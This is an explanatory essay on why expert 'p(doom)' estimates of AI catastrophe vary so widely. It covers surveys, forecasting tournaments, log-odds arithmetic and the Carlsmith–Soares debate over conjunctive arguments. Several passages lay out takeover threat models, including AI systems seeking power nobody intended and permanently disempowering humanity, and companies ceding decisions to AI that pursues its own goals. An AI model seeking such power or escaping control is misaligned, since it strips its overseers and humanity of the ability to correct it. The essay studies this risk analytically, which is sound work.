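# Why expert estimates of AI catastrophe cluster near the extremes

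## What the estimates are and where they come from

P(doom) is an informal term for a person's probability that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause human extinction or a comparably bad and lasting outcome. It began as shorthand among AI researchers and in the rationalist community, an online group interested in how to reason about evidence. The term spread to the press in 2023, when several prominent scientists began to warn about AI.

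Experts' estimates of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI differ enormously. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) gives a range with a computer scientist at each end. Roman Yampolskiy, who works on AI safety at the University of Louisville, put the chance at 99% in a 2024 post. Field summarizes a 2023 post by Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for work on neural networks, as putting it at "effectively zero", though the paper's reference list gives his estimate as under 1%. LeCun still held this view on 1 October 2026, when Forlini (2026) reported it in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*.

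Many well-known people give estimates between these extremes. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, said in 2024 that the existential threat was above 50%, according to If Anyone Builds It's *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*. That was his own impression, and he lowered it to 10–20% after allowing for the views of other experts. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) reports that he called 10% "not unreasonable" in a 2026 BBC interview and added that nobody really knows how to make a sensible estimate. Lila Ibrahim, an executive at Google DeepMind, would say only "It's not zero" when Fortune (2026) asked her that August about human extinction.

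The debate over AI catastrophe reached a mass audience in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned with a post accusing the leading laboratories of "gambling with our lives". The post drew more than 110 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly backed Coxon and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) pointed out that such numbers were already familiar within the field. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said a year earlier that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), the mathematician Timothy Gowers remarked that in some circles a 30% chance of everyone dying within five years is not an extreme position.

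### What kind of number this is

All these figures are subjective probabilities, which measure how strongly a person believes something on a scale from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). Someone whose probability is 10% should think it fair to bet one pound for a profit of nine, although the winner of a bet on extinction could not collect. An airline passenger's chance of dying can be estimated from a century of flights, but there is no comparable record for AI-caused extinction.

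In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, Shendruk (2026) calls p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign". She cites the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue that forecasters have no special knowledge or models that make their hunches better than anyone else's. Hinton partly agrees. He told CNN that people who offer such probabilities are "just giving you their gut feeling" (quoted in Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*). The criticism describes the evidence fairly, but the numbers are still useful because "unlikely" can mean one in ten or one in ten thousand, and people would act differently on the two. Gowers calculates that if mathematicians could cut the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would exceed eight million.

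We have no ordinary way to learn whether a hunch about extinction deserves trust. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, ties each forecast to something measurable, sets a deadline and waits. Over many forecasts, one can then check calibration, meaning that about a tenth of the events a person rates at 10% should happen. Extinction is a single event, and if it happens, nobody will be left to score the forecasts. Survival would be only weak evidence about whose forecast was better. If one person gives extinction a 10% chance over the coming decade and another gives it 0.1%, they give survival 90% and 99.9%. Survival would therefore favour the second person by a ratio of 99.9 to 90, or about 1.1. By comparison, a single toss that lands heads favours a two-headed coin over a fair one by a ratio of 2.

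Tetlock's newer project, the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, tries to get around this by having AI systems also forecast smaller disasters, starting from the loss of a billion pounds or a thousand lives, which people can observe and score. Harford reports that its forecasters put the chance of AI killing about a tenth of humanity below 0.5% by 2030 and below 5% by 2050. The approach assumes that small disasters carry information about total ones. That assumption is hard to reconcile with Yampolskiy's argument in Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy* that an ordinary security failure allows a second try, while a failure with superintelligence (AI superior to all humans in every domain) does not.

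### What counts as doom, and by when

Extinction means that no humans are left. Hubinger's figure is for extinction, and Gowers says at the start of his essay that he means only extinction. Existential catastrophe is a broader term that covers both extinction and a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. It can include futures in which people live on with no say in what happens, "like animals in a zoo," as Yampolskiy told Fridman. Yampolskiy also has separate names for a future in which everyone wishes they were dead and one in which machines have taken over the work that gave people's lives meaning.

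The forecasting studies used in later sections define a global catastrophe as an event that kills more than 10% of people alive within a few years. This overlaps only partly with existential catastrophe. A plague that killed a fifth of humanity would be a global catastrophe but not an existential one if the survivors rebuilt everything, while a permanent seizure of power by machines that killed no one would be existential without meeting the 10% threshold. The loosest definition is the survey wording that If Anyone Builds It quotes, "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)", which leaves each respondent to decide what else counts. Amodei's "really, really badly" is similarly open to interpretation.

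The choice of outcome can more than double one person's number. In April 2023 Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher, published separate answers to several versions of the question:

- 22% that AI takes over
- 20% that most humans die within ten years of the building of AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete
- 46% that humanity has irreversibly messed up its future within those same ten years

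A journalist could quote any of these as Christiano's p(doom). He warned readers to treat the figures as having half a significant digit, since he might say 50% one day and 33% or 66% another.

Estimates are also hard to compare because they cover different periods. Hubinger's estimate covers a decade. When Fridman asked how likely superintelligent AI was to destroy human civilisation, Yampolskiy first replied "What's the timeframe?", and Fridman suggested a hundred years. If the risk were 10% in every decade, it would be 65% over a century (1 − 0.9¹⁰), so two people could agree completely about the danger while one reported 10% and the other 65%. Few people expect the risk to be constant, though. Many people who are worried think the danger is concentrated around the arrival of very capable systems, and for them the date of that arrival matters more than the length of the period.

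People also drop or change deadlines when they repeat estimates. Shendruk quotes Hubinger's sentence about the next decade but then gives the deadline as 2030, six years too early. Yampolskiy's figure is 99% for an existential catastrophe in Field's paper, 99.9% for human extinction within a hundred years in Business Insider, and 99.99% with "many more nines" in Fridman's introduction.

The estimates also rest on different conditions. Some people estimate the chance of disaster if someone builds superintelligence, while others estimate the overall chance. A person who puts the first at 50%, and thinks there is a 20% chance that anyone builds superintelligence, has an overall estimate of 10% for disaster from superintelligence. Assumptions about precautions matter too. Christiano put the probability of a takeover by AI systems that humans build at 15% given realistic efforts to prevent it,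 and at about 50% given none.

Public lists of p(doom) values mostly omit the date, deadline and conditions attached to each estimate. Shendruk's table puts Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-author of a book arguing that superintelligence would kill everyone, above 95% and Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety above 80%, with none of these details for either. The campaign group PauseAI warns in its *List of p(doom) values* that definitions differ and that the time horizon is often missing. Simon Fraser University's *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position* includes a similar caution about direct comparison. Two well-known estimates may therefore differ partly because people were answering different questions. That is unlikely to explain the whole gap between Yampolskiy's 99% and LeCun's "effectively zero", since no definition of doom in common use would reconcile them.

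### Four kinds of source

Public statements, like those above, come from people who chose to speak or whom journalists and podcast hosts chose to ask, so they show the range of views but not how common each view is. In mass surveys, chiefly the AI Impacts survey of researchers who have published at leading AI venues, thousands of researchers answer the same questions, most of whom have never announced a p(doom). In forecasting tournaments, such as the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, the outcome and deadline are set in advance, and participants argue with one another before they settle on a number. Members of standing panels, such as the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel that began in 2025, are surveyed repeatedly so that researchers can see whether their opinions change.

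### Averages and scales

Studies usually summarize their answers with a median or a mean, and on this subject the two can differ widely. Suppose five people answer 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 90%. The median, or middle answer, is 5%. The mean, the sum divided by five, is about 21%, more than twice the second-highest answer. If the most worried person goes from 90% to 99%, the mean rises to 23% and the median stays the same. Disagreement among the sceptics barely affects either statistic. If the least worried person drops from 0.1% to one in a million, a thousandfold change, the mean falls by about 0.02 of a percentage point and the median doesn't change.

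Seeing that disagreement requires a different scale, log-odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, p/(1 − p). Log-odds are the logarithm of the odds, here in base 10, so each increase of 1 multiplies the odds by ten, a factor also called an order of magnitude.

| Probability | Odds (for : against) | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1 : 9,999 | −4 |
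| 1% | 1 : 99 | −2 |
| 50% | 1 : 1 | 0 |
| 99% | 99 : 1 | +2 |

The gap between two estimates depends on the scale used to measure it. In percentage points, 0.01% and 1% are less than one point apart, while 50% and 99% are 49 points apart. In log-odds, the two gaps are about equal, because the odds differ by a factor of about 100 in each pair. As a ratio of probabilities, 1% is 100 times 0.01%, while 99% is less than twice 50%.

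Evidence adds up on a log-odds scale. By Bayes' rule, a person's new odds are the old odds multiplied by how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false, and taking logarithms turns that multiplication into addition. An observation ten times more probable in a world headed for catastrophe than in a safe one should therefore move everybody up by the same amount on this scale, whatever their starting estimate. Somebody at 0.01% needs four such observations to reach even odds, and somebody at 1% needs two. The first observation would take the person at 0.01% to only 0.1%, and the person at 1% to only about 9%.

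What counts as "near the extremes" depends on the scale. On a percentage scale, all estimates below 1% bunch together at the left edge, and Yampolskiy's 99%, 99.9% and 99.99% are almost indistinguishable at the right. On a base-10 log-odds scale, those three figures are about 2, 3 and 4, and the estimates below 1% spread out over several units.

### Four explanations

An argument about risk is conjunctive if the outcome requires several things to all happen. The probability of the outcome is then the product of their conditional probabilities, so five steps at 50% each give about 3%. An argument is disjunctive if any one of several routes is enough, as in Yampolskiy's remark to Fridman that attackers "only need to find one exploit". Five independent routes at 50% each give about 97%.

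One explanation for the spread of estimates is that people arrive at tiny numbers when they treat catastrophe as a chain of necessary steps, and at huge ones when they treat survival that way. Another is that some experts think of AI as a tool its owners can switch off, while others think of it as an agent with its own goals. A third is that people sort into communities whose members read the same arguments, trust the same colleagues and end up with similar figures. The last concerns elicitation, the way researchers get probabilities from people, and holds that the wording, answer format, examples and order of the questions produce much of the spread.

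## Do the answers really form two clusters?

Individual answers don't form two clear clusters in either a 2023 survey of AI researchers or a 2022 forecasting tournament on existential risk, both of which were large. In percentages, both have many low answers and a long tail of higher ones, and the tournament answers range over many orders of magnitude. The contrast between Yampolskiy and LeCun suggests two camps with few people in between, but public statements can't show whether that picture is right. Pooling groups chosen for their opposing views can produce two peaks, and plotting the same answers on a different scale can create or remove them.

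### The 2023 AI Impacts survey

AI Impacts, a research organisation in Berkeley, surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 results, and a revised version with the same title appeared in a journal in 2025 (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues). In October 2023 the team emailed every author they could reach who had published at one of six leading AI venues in 2022. About 18,500 emails arrived, and 2,778 people (15%) answered at least one question and were each paid $50. The invitation gave the topic only as "the future of AI progress", to make it harder for people to choose whether to take part based on their views about risk.

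The main question on outcomes asked respondents to assume that "high-level machine intelligence" will exist at some point. The survey defined this as unaided machines that can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents then divided 100% among five kinds of long-run effect on humanity, with no deadline. The results page, AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), gives the medians and means of 2,704 answers.

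| Long-run effect on humanity | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely good, for example much greater human flourishing | 10% | 23% |
| More good than bad | 25% | 29% |
| Roughly neutral | 20% | 21% |
| More bad than good | 15% | 18% |
| Extremely bad, for example human extinction | 5% | 9% |

Because of the opening assumption, these are conditional estimates.

The median respondent put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5%, while 58% of respondents put it at 5% or higher and 38% at 10% or higher. Grace and colleagues found that one in ten put it at 25% or higher. AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* warns against misreading the median to mean that 5% of researchers expect such an outcome.

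These shares, together with the mean, limit how many people can have been close to certain of disaster. If everybody had given the lowest answer that fits the shares, with 10% of people answering 25%, 28% answering 10%, 20% answering 5%, and 42% answering zero, the mean would have been 6.3%. The actual mean was 9%, which is 2.7 percentage points higher. Moving one respondent in a hundred from 25% to 75% raises the mean by half a point, so at most about 5% of respondents can have answered 75% or more. The true share is probably well below that, since many people will have answered above the bottom of their band. If this survey contains a second cluster near certainty, it is very small.

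Grace and colleagues also plot 800 randomly chosen answers as vertical bars, one per person, ordered from most optimistic on the left to most pessimistic on the right. Each bar is divided into five coloured bands for the five outcomes. Some bars at the ends are almost entirely good or almost entirely bad, but most mix the outcomes, whereas a field split into two camps would produce mostly bars of those two kinds. 64% of respondents gave some probability to both the extremely good and the extremely bad outcome. Among those who thought good outcomes more likely than bad, 48% still put at least 5% on an extremely bad one, and among those who thought bad outcomes more likely, 59% put at least 5% on an extremely good one. Because the chart orders people by overall optimism, it does not directly show how the "extremely bad" answers are distributed.

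Each respondent also received one of three direct questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The simplest wording, which named no deadline or particular cause, went to 1,321 people. Their median was again 5%, but their mean was 16.2%. The interquartile range, the span of the middle half of the answers, was 19 percentage points. The standard deviation, which measures how far answers typically lie from the mean, was 23 points. People were therefore more divided on this question than on the five-way one, but still far from completely polarised. If everyone had answered either 0% or 100%, with the same mean, the standard deviation would have been about 37 points.

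### Who answered, and whether they divide into groups

With a response rate of 15%, the sample could be biased. Grace and colleagues looked up public information on 369 respondents and 589 people who had not responded. People working in industry were 61% as common among the respondents, and researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average person contacted. Neither imbalance seems to have affected the risk estimates much. Academics and industry researchers had the same median of 5% on the extinction questions, and 56% of researchers with more than 10,000 citations gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, compared with 58% of all respondents. The largest regional difference was that people who had studied as undergraduates in Asia had a median of 10% on the extinction questions, compared with 5% for those who had studied in Europe or North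 America.

One table in the paper seems to show two camps, but it conflicts with another. In the first table, 71% of people who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave an extremely bad outcome a probability above 10%, compared with 34% of people who had thought little about the subject. The second table gives a median of 5% on the same question for people who had thought more, which is impossible if 71% of them answered above 10%. At least one of the tables must be wrong or must describe a different group. The questions that asked directly about extinction suggest a smaller difference, with medians of 9% for people who had thought more and 5% for people who had thought less.

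The median for "extremely bad" was also 5% in 2016 and 2022. The upper part of the distribution has moved more. Between 2022 and 2023, the share of respondents who answered 10% or higher fell from 48% to 38%, and the mean fell from 14% to 9%. AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2024, but in June 2026 the *FAQ* on its methods still listed the results as "coming soon".

### What answers in percentages hide

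Survey respondents like round numbers. For the extinction questions, AI Impacts notes that the 45th percentile, the answer that 45% of people fall at or below, is 5%. The median is also 5%, so at least one person in twenty must have answered exactly 5%. A detailed histogram would have spikes at round numbers like this, and each spike would not necessarily represent a separate school of thought.

Rounding causes a more serious problem at the low end. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, writes in the FAQ that many of the 0% and 1% entries might be better represented by tiny fractions of a percent. She points out that this would not affect the median and would barely affect the mean. It would matter a lot on a log-odds scale, where 1% and one in a million are four orders of magnitude apart. The five-way question also discourages tiny answers, since anyone who puts one in a million on extinction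 has to make the other four numbers add up to 99.9999%. So although the survey is good evidence of how many researchers are very worried, it can't reliably show how unworried the others are.

Yes-or-no questions show even less about how opinion is distributed, because they sort respondents into two groups whatever their range of views. Grace and colleagues mention a 2022 survey of computational linguistics researchers in which 36% agreed and 64% disagreed that AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war.

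### Individual answers in the persuasion tournament

The participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament were experts in AI and other fields, and superforecasters, who are generalists with outstanding records on short-term questions. They could enter probabilities as small as they liked. Grilo (2024), in *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, examined 163 of their forecasts of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100.

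Grilo gives the answers as annual risks, spread evenly over the 78 years from the start of 2023 to the end of 2100. An annual risk of *a* corresponds to a total risk of 1 − (1 − *a*)⁷⁸. Converted back in this way, the answers other than zero look like this:

| Position in the list | Annual risk | Risk by 2100 | Log-odds (base 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 1.28 × 10⁻¹³ | 1 in 100 billion | −11 |
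| 5th percentile | 1.21 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.0001% | −6.0 |
| Median | 0.0129% | 1% | −2.0 |
| 95th percentile | 0.593% | 37% | −0.2 |
| Highest | 3.19% | 92% | +1.1 |

On a percentage scale, half of these answers fall between 0% and 1% and the other half range from 1% to 92%, forming a cluster near zero with a long tail to the right. On a log-odds scale, the longer tail is on the left. The 95th percentile is less than two units above the median, while the 5th percentile is four units below it. Most of the disagreement on this scale is among people who all think extinction by AI is improbable. Most readers would consider someone at one in a million and someone at 1% both unworried, yet the two estimates are as far apart in log-odds as 1% and 99%.

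Seven more people, six of them superforecasters, answered exactly zero. Zero has log-odds of minus infinity, and under Bayes' rule no evidence could move a person who really held it. Grilo supposes that these forecasters meant an astronomically low risk, and he leaves them out of his percentiles. Zeros make up 4.3% of the 163 answers, so counting them would have put the 5th percentile among the very smallest positive answers.

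The 29 AI experts in the tournament are the group most relevant to whether opinion splits into two camps. Two of them gave answers several orders of magnitude below everyone else's. On a logarithmic scale, the other 27 answers are spread fairly evenly from about one in a thousand to near certainty, with no obvious gap in the middle. With so few people, a modest gap or bulge could easily be due to chance, but the answers show no sign of crowding towards two extremes. The answers of the 15 participants who specialised in existential risk in general differed by only one or two orders of magnitude.

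### How the scale makes the shape

Histogram bins that are equally wide in log-odds are not equally wide in percentages. Doubling the odds from 1:1 to 2:1 takes a person from 50% to about 67%, a change of about 17 percentage points. Doubling them from 1:100 to 2:100 is an equal step in log-odds, but it takes a person only from about 1% to about 2%. If equally many people fall within each step, those near 1% will be packed about 17 times more tightly on a percentage scale. The same thing happens near 100%, so converting log-odds to percentages piles people up at both ends.

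It is possible to work out how much disagreement is enough for this to produce two peaks. The calculation is simplest with natural logarithms, so let *x* = ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). (One unit in base 10 is about 2.3 of these natural units.) Suppose that people's values of *x* follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with its centre at 0, which is a probability of 50%, and a standard deviation of σ. There are no camps in this population. To get the density of answers on the percentage scale, multiply the bell curve by the packing factor, which is 1/(*p*(1 − *p*)):

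density at *p* ∝ exp(−*x*²/2σ²) / (*p*(1 − *p*))

Moving away from 50%, the bell curve falls and the packing factor rises. To see which effect is stronger, take the logarithm of the density and differentiate with respect to *x*. The slope is

(2*p* − 1) − *x*/σ²

Near 50%, 2*p* − 1 is approximately *x*/2, so the slope is approximately *x*(1/2 − 1/σ²). If σ² is less than 2, the density falls in both directions from 50%, which is its only peak. If σ² is greater than 2, the density rises in both directions, so 50% is a low point with a peak on either side.

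The threshold is a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.4. That is not extreme disagreement, since about two-thirds of the people in such a population would answer between 20% and 80%. Beyond the threshold, the peaks move outwards quickly:

| Standard deviation of *x* | Middle two-thirds of answers | Peaks on the percentage scale | Height of peaks compared with the density at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
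| 1 | 27% to 73% | 50% only | – |
| 1.5 | 18% to 82% | 22% and 78% | 1.02 times |
| 2 | 12% to 88% | 2% and 98% | 1.9 times |
| 2.5 | 8% to 92% | 0.2% and 99.8% | 5.7 times |

The last row describes a single population whose opinions vary smoothly around 50%. Someone who saw only the histogram in percentages would conclude that there were two camps, one sure of survival and the other sure of doom.

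Real groups are not centred on 50%, and a lower centre makes a second peak harder to get. For a median of 5%, the centre of the bell curve is at ln(0.05/0.95), or about −2.9, and the slope becomes (2*p* − 1) − (*x* + 2.9)/σ². There is always a peak near zero. A second peak appears only if the slope turns positive again at higher probabilities. This first happens at a standard deviation of about 2.5, and the new peak emerges near 91%.

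The AI Impacts answers are less spread out than this. In a bell curve with a median of 5% and a standard deviation of 2.5, about 23% of people would answer 25% or more. Only one in ten did so on the five-way question, which would fit a standard deviation of about 1.4. Answers to the direct extinction question come closer to the threshold. A bell curve with a standard deviation of 2.3 has an interquartile range of about 19 percentage points, a mean of about 16% and a standard deviation in percentages of about 22 points, all close to what Grace and colleagues found. One population with a single centre can therefore account for these figures, though the fit doesn't prove that the answers follow a bell curve, particularly at the low end, where rounding hides so much. The fit also suggests that if opinions became slightly more spread out, a small second peak could appear near 90% without a new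 camp forming.

No single bell curve in log-odds fits the tournament answers. With a median of 1%, the curve would need a standard deviation of about 2.9 to have a second peak. The distance from the median to the 95th percentile implies a standard deviation of about 2.5, while the distance to the 5th percentile implies about 5.6. The overall spread is easily large enough to create a second peak, but too much of it is below the median, where it only adds to the cluster of answers near zero.

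### When two groups make two peaks

Two real groups can also produce two peaks, but even groups with very different averages do not always do so. Suppose two groups are the same size and their log-odds follow bell curves with the same standard deviation. A bell curve is dome-shaped within one standard deviation of its centre and bends upwards, like the side of a bowl, further out. The combined curve dips at the midpoint between the two centres only if both curves bend upwards there, so the centres must be more than two standard deviations apart. If they are closer, the combined curve has a single peak halfway between them, at an answer that neither group favours.

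The clearest case of two groups is a 2023 adversarial collaboration, in which people sceptical of AI risk and people concerned about it worked together on their disagreement. The sceptics' median was 0.12% and the concerned group's was 20%. In base-10 log-odds these are −2.92 and −0.60, a gap of 2.3. Two equal-sized groups centred there would form two peaks if the standard deviation within each were below about 1.16, a factor of about 14 in the odds. At that limit, about two-thirds of the sceptics would answer between 0.008% and 1.7%, and about two-thirds of the concerned group between 1.7% and 78%. There would therefore be two peaks as long as fewer than about one person in six in each group was on the other group's side of 1.7%.

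That condition is easy to meet when organisers recruit people because they disagree. The gap in the middle is then partly a result of the recruitment, so it is not evidence that few experts hold intermediate views.

The tournament shows what can happen when the organisers do not select people in that way. Its superforecasters had a median of 0.38% and its AI experts a median of 3%, roughly eight times as high. In log-odds the medians are only 0.9 powers of ten apart, so two equal-sized groups would produce a dip between them only if the standard deviation within each were below 0.45. The AI experts' answers vary far more than that. Answers spread evenly from 0.1% to about 90% have a standard deviation of about 1.15 powers of ten, even before adding the two outliers. There were also three times as many superforecasters as AI experts, and unequal numbers make a dip harder to produce. The medians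 are uncertain, and Grace and colleagues quote overlapping 95% confidence intervals of 0.10% to 0.75% for the superforecasters and 0.49% to 10% for the AI experts.

The distribution of answers is therefore a poor guide to what causes the disagreement. Two communities that read different arguments and trust different people could produce a single broad hump if members of each disagreed enough among themselves. A single community could produce two peaks in percentages just because its members' opinions varied widely around 50%.

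### Nobody has published a formal test

Hartigan's dip test is a common way to judge whether a set of numbers has more than one peak. It measures how far the data depart from the closest single-peaked distribution, and then how often chance alone would produce a departure that large. Neither Grace and colleagues nor Grilo ran such a test, and no one else seems to have published one for either set of answers. AI Impacts has released the anonymised survey responses, so other researchers could run one on them.

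An analyst testing for two clusters would first have to choose a scale, because the same answers can have one peak in log-odds and two in percentages. The analyst would also need to allow for rounding, since a test could wrongly count the spikes at 5% and 10% as separate groups. Answers of exactly zero have no position on a log-odds scale, so the analyst has to assign them one. If the tournament's seven zeros were replaced with one in a quadrillion, for example, they would form a small peak of their own at a value 10,000 times smaller than the lowest positive answer.

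## The view that the structure of the reasoning drives estimates apart

Two people can be equally unsure about every step of an argument and still reach very different probabilities of catastrophe, because one assumes that catastrophe requires all the steps and the other assumes that survival does. A 2021 exchange between two researchers who both took the danger seriously shows how much this choice can affect an estimate and the limits of its effect.

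### Six things that must go wrong

Joseph Carlsmith set out the best-known conjunctive argument on the subject in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), while working at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. He considers one kind of disaster, in which AI systems seek power that nobody meant them to have and humanity permanently loses control to them by 2070. These systems, which he calls APS (advanced, planning, strategically aware) systems, outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives, and understand what they would gain from having power over people.

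He gives each premise a probability on the assumption that all the earlier ones are true, so the numbers can simply be multiplied.

| Premise (by 2070) | Probability, given the earlier premises | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
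| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The two 40% figures lower the total most. On premise 3, Carlsmith thinks that training systems strongly against visible power-seeking may help a lot, and that ordinary testing should expose many problems before anyone deploys a system. On premise 5, he points out that a trillion dollars is only about six times the damage done by Hurricane Katrina, far short of the defeat of the whole species. Governments and companies would have time to respond in many of the futures he considers, particularly if AI improves gradually.

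Carlsmith didn't put much weight on the exact result. When he used low and high probabilities for the premises, their product ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and he said that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% with his mood. He also regarded the product as a lower bound, since AI systems could take over even if one of the premises were false. In May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10%.

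A revision like that needs only modest changes to the premises' probabilities. Raising the first five by about 15% of their value (from 65% to 75%, from 80% to 92%, from 40% to 46%, and so on) doubles the product. Larger differences compound in the same way, so someone who gives each of six premises 90% gets 53%, while someone who gives each 60% gets under 5%. Their totals differ by a factor of 11, although most people would call both of them "fairly confident" about every premise.

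### What happened when a pessimist filled in the same premises

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thought Carlsmith's 5% was much too low. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021), he began with a shorter version of the argument from Carlsmith's appendix. Carlsmith gives its three premises 65%, 35% and 20%, which again makes about 5%. Soares gave them 85%, 95% and 95%, which makes 77%. He then gave his own probabilities for the six-premise version, which make 69%. He thought both totals were somewhat low.

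Carlsmith and Soares used the same structure, multiplying their probabilities for the same six premises, but got 5% and 69%, which differ by a factor of 13. Their disagreement about premises 3 and 5 accounts for a factor of more than five, and smaller disagreements about the other four account for the rest. A conjunctive argument does not necessarily produce a low estimate when someone is confident that each step will happen. For Soares, going from three steps to six changed the estimate by only eight percentage points.

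The two men disagreed about premise 5 for reasons unrelated to arithmetic. Soares expects few AI systems to be able to do a trillion dollars of damage but not kill everyone, so he doubts that the world will get a warning of that size. He also expects people to waste any warning they do get. His example was COVID-19. It was a ten-trillion-dollar warning about pandemics, but he expected governments to keep allowing experiments that make viruses more dangerous. Carlsmith found the example fairly compelling but thought that an AI system that killed 50 million people would lead to bans on research and even threats of war against countries that built similar systems. But he said he was considering whether premises 4 and 5 were more closely linked than his numbers implied.

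Soares also objected to estimating the risk by multiplying the probabilities of separate steps. People who want to look reasonably uncertain tend to give each step a probability near 50%, and multiplying *n* of these gives about 1 in 2ⁿ. Three steps give about 12.5% and six give about 1.6%. Carlsmith's 5% falls between these figures, and Soares worried that the number of steps had produced it.

Carlsmith had written the three-premise version partly to guard against this. A separate problem is that people may give any claim a low probability because doing so seems properly sceptical, so he also restated the argument in positive terms, as a list of ways for humanity to escape catastrophe. The restatement gave a 95% chance of avoiding catastrophe, but Soares pointed out that it did not answer Soares's objection. Any one of the escapes is enough, so somebody who gives each of six escapes a 50%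 chance will conclude that humanity has a 63 in 64 chance of escaping. He argued that the real test is to list the things that must all go right.

### The same numbers, combined both ways

The size of the effect depends on how sure people are about the steps. In the table below, the six steps are either all required for catastrophe or all required for survival.

| Probability of each step | Chance of catastrophe if catastrophe needs all six | Chance of catastrophe if survival needs all six |
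|---|---|---|
| 90% | 53% | 47% |
| 70% | 12% | 88% |
| 50% | 1.6% | 98% |

At 90% per step, the two structures give almost the same answer, by coincidence. At 50%, they give answers near opposite ends of the scale. A person who knows nothing about any of the steps, and so gives each one 50%, ends up almost certain of survival or almost certain of doom, depending on which list they use. If experts are unsure about the details but disagree over which list is right, they could form two groups with very confident and incompatible conclusions.

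Soares's example lists three conditions for survival: at least 20 years to prepare, a technical problem that turns out to be pretty easy, and a research community that takes the problem seriously and handles it competently. Probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% would give a 22.5% chance of survival. He made up these numbers to illustrate the argument, and they are not his estimates.

Carlsmith replied that people might survive even if not all three conditions hold. For instance, a competent research community might solve the problem in 15 years. If humanity has a 30% chance of surviving when at least one condition fails, the overall chance of survival is 0.225 + 0.775 × 0.3, or about 46%, twice the original figure. The same correction applies to Carlsmith's premises, because a catastrophe could happen without one of them, which raises the total probability of catastrophe. Treating a condition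 as necessary when it only makes the outcome more likely pushes both estimates towards an extreme.

Carlsmith argued that some claims do require several unlikely things to happen. If someone predicts that you will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you, it is right to multiply the probabilities of the steps. For other claims, the steps are artificial. He thinks the skill is to divide a claim into as many steps as it actually contains, and he doubts that the case for AI catastrophe can have fewer than two or three, since powerful systems have to exist and people then have to lose to them.

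*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) is a good example of reasoning from the survival side. Growiec and Prettner define transformative AI as AI that can do every economically valuable task better than humans. They expect it to take over the most important decisions, because companies that kept slower human decision-makers would lose to companies that did not, and because the AI would seek resources for its own goals. They also expect the takeover to be irreversible. Good outcomes then depend on alignment, which means making the AI's goals compatible with human flourishing, succeeding at the first critical attempt.

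On this account, Carlsmith's premises 4 and 5 are almost certain to hold once misaligned systems of this kind exist. Setting both to 100% and keeping his other four figures raises his overall estimate from 5% to about 20%. Growiec and Prettner add that their analysis leaves out accidents and deliberate misuse by people, so the total risk from AI should be higher.

They also invoke an "Anna Karenina principle", according to which there is only one way to specify the right goals for an AI but many ways to get them wrong. This disjunctive argument is weaker than it sounds, because the number of ways to fail is weak evidence about the probability of failure. Only one of millions of keys opens a door lock, but the owner can still open it reliably. Our chance of finding the right goals depends on how good our search methods are, which Carlsmith and Soares disagree about in premise 3.

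### When the steps are not independent

Multiplying the probabilities of the steps is always correct if each probability takes the earlier steps into account. But people often judge the later steps as if they were in the world they expect, when they should assume that several things they didn't expect have already happened.

In a 2016 post, Yudkowsky called the resulting mistake the "multiple-stage fallacy". His main example was the statistician Nate Silver's August 2015 forecast that Donald Trump had a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Silver listed six stages that Trump would have to survive. In an extract reprinted in Hot Air's *Donald Trump's six stages of doom* (2015), he explained that he got 2% by assuming a 50% chance at each remaining stage. By the time Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had passed four of them. Silver's method implied a 25% chance of passing the last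 two, while it was 74% on prediction markets. Trump's earlier victories had shown that he was a much stronger candidate than Silver had assumed, so they should have raised the probabilities for the later stages.

Yudkowsky also pointed out that people forget there may be ways around a stage, and that they avoid probabilities close to 100%, so anyone who lists enough stages can make anything look improbable. To match the market's 74%, a forecaster would have needed to give the two remaining stages probabilities of about 90% and 80%, which would have sounded overconfident to many people.

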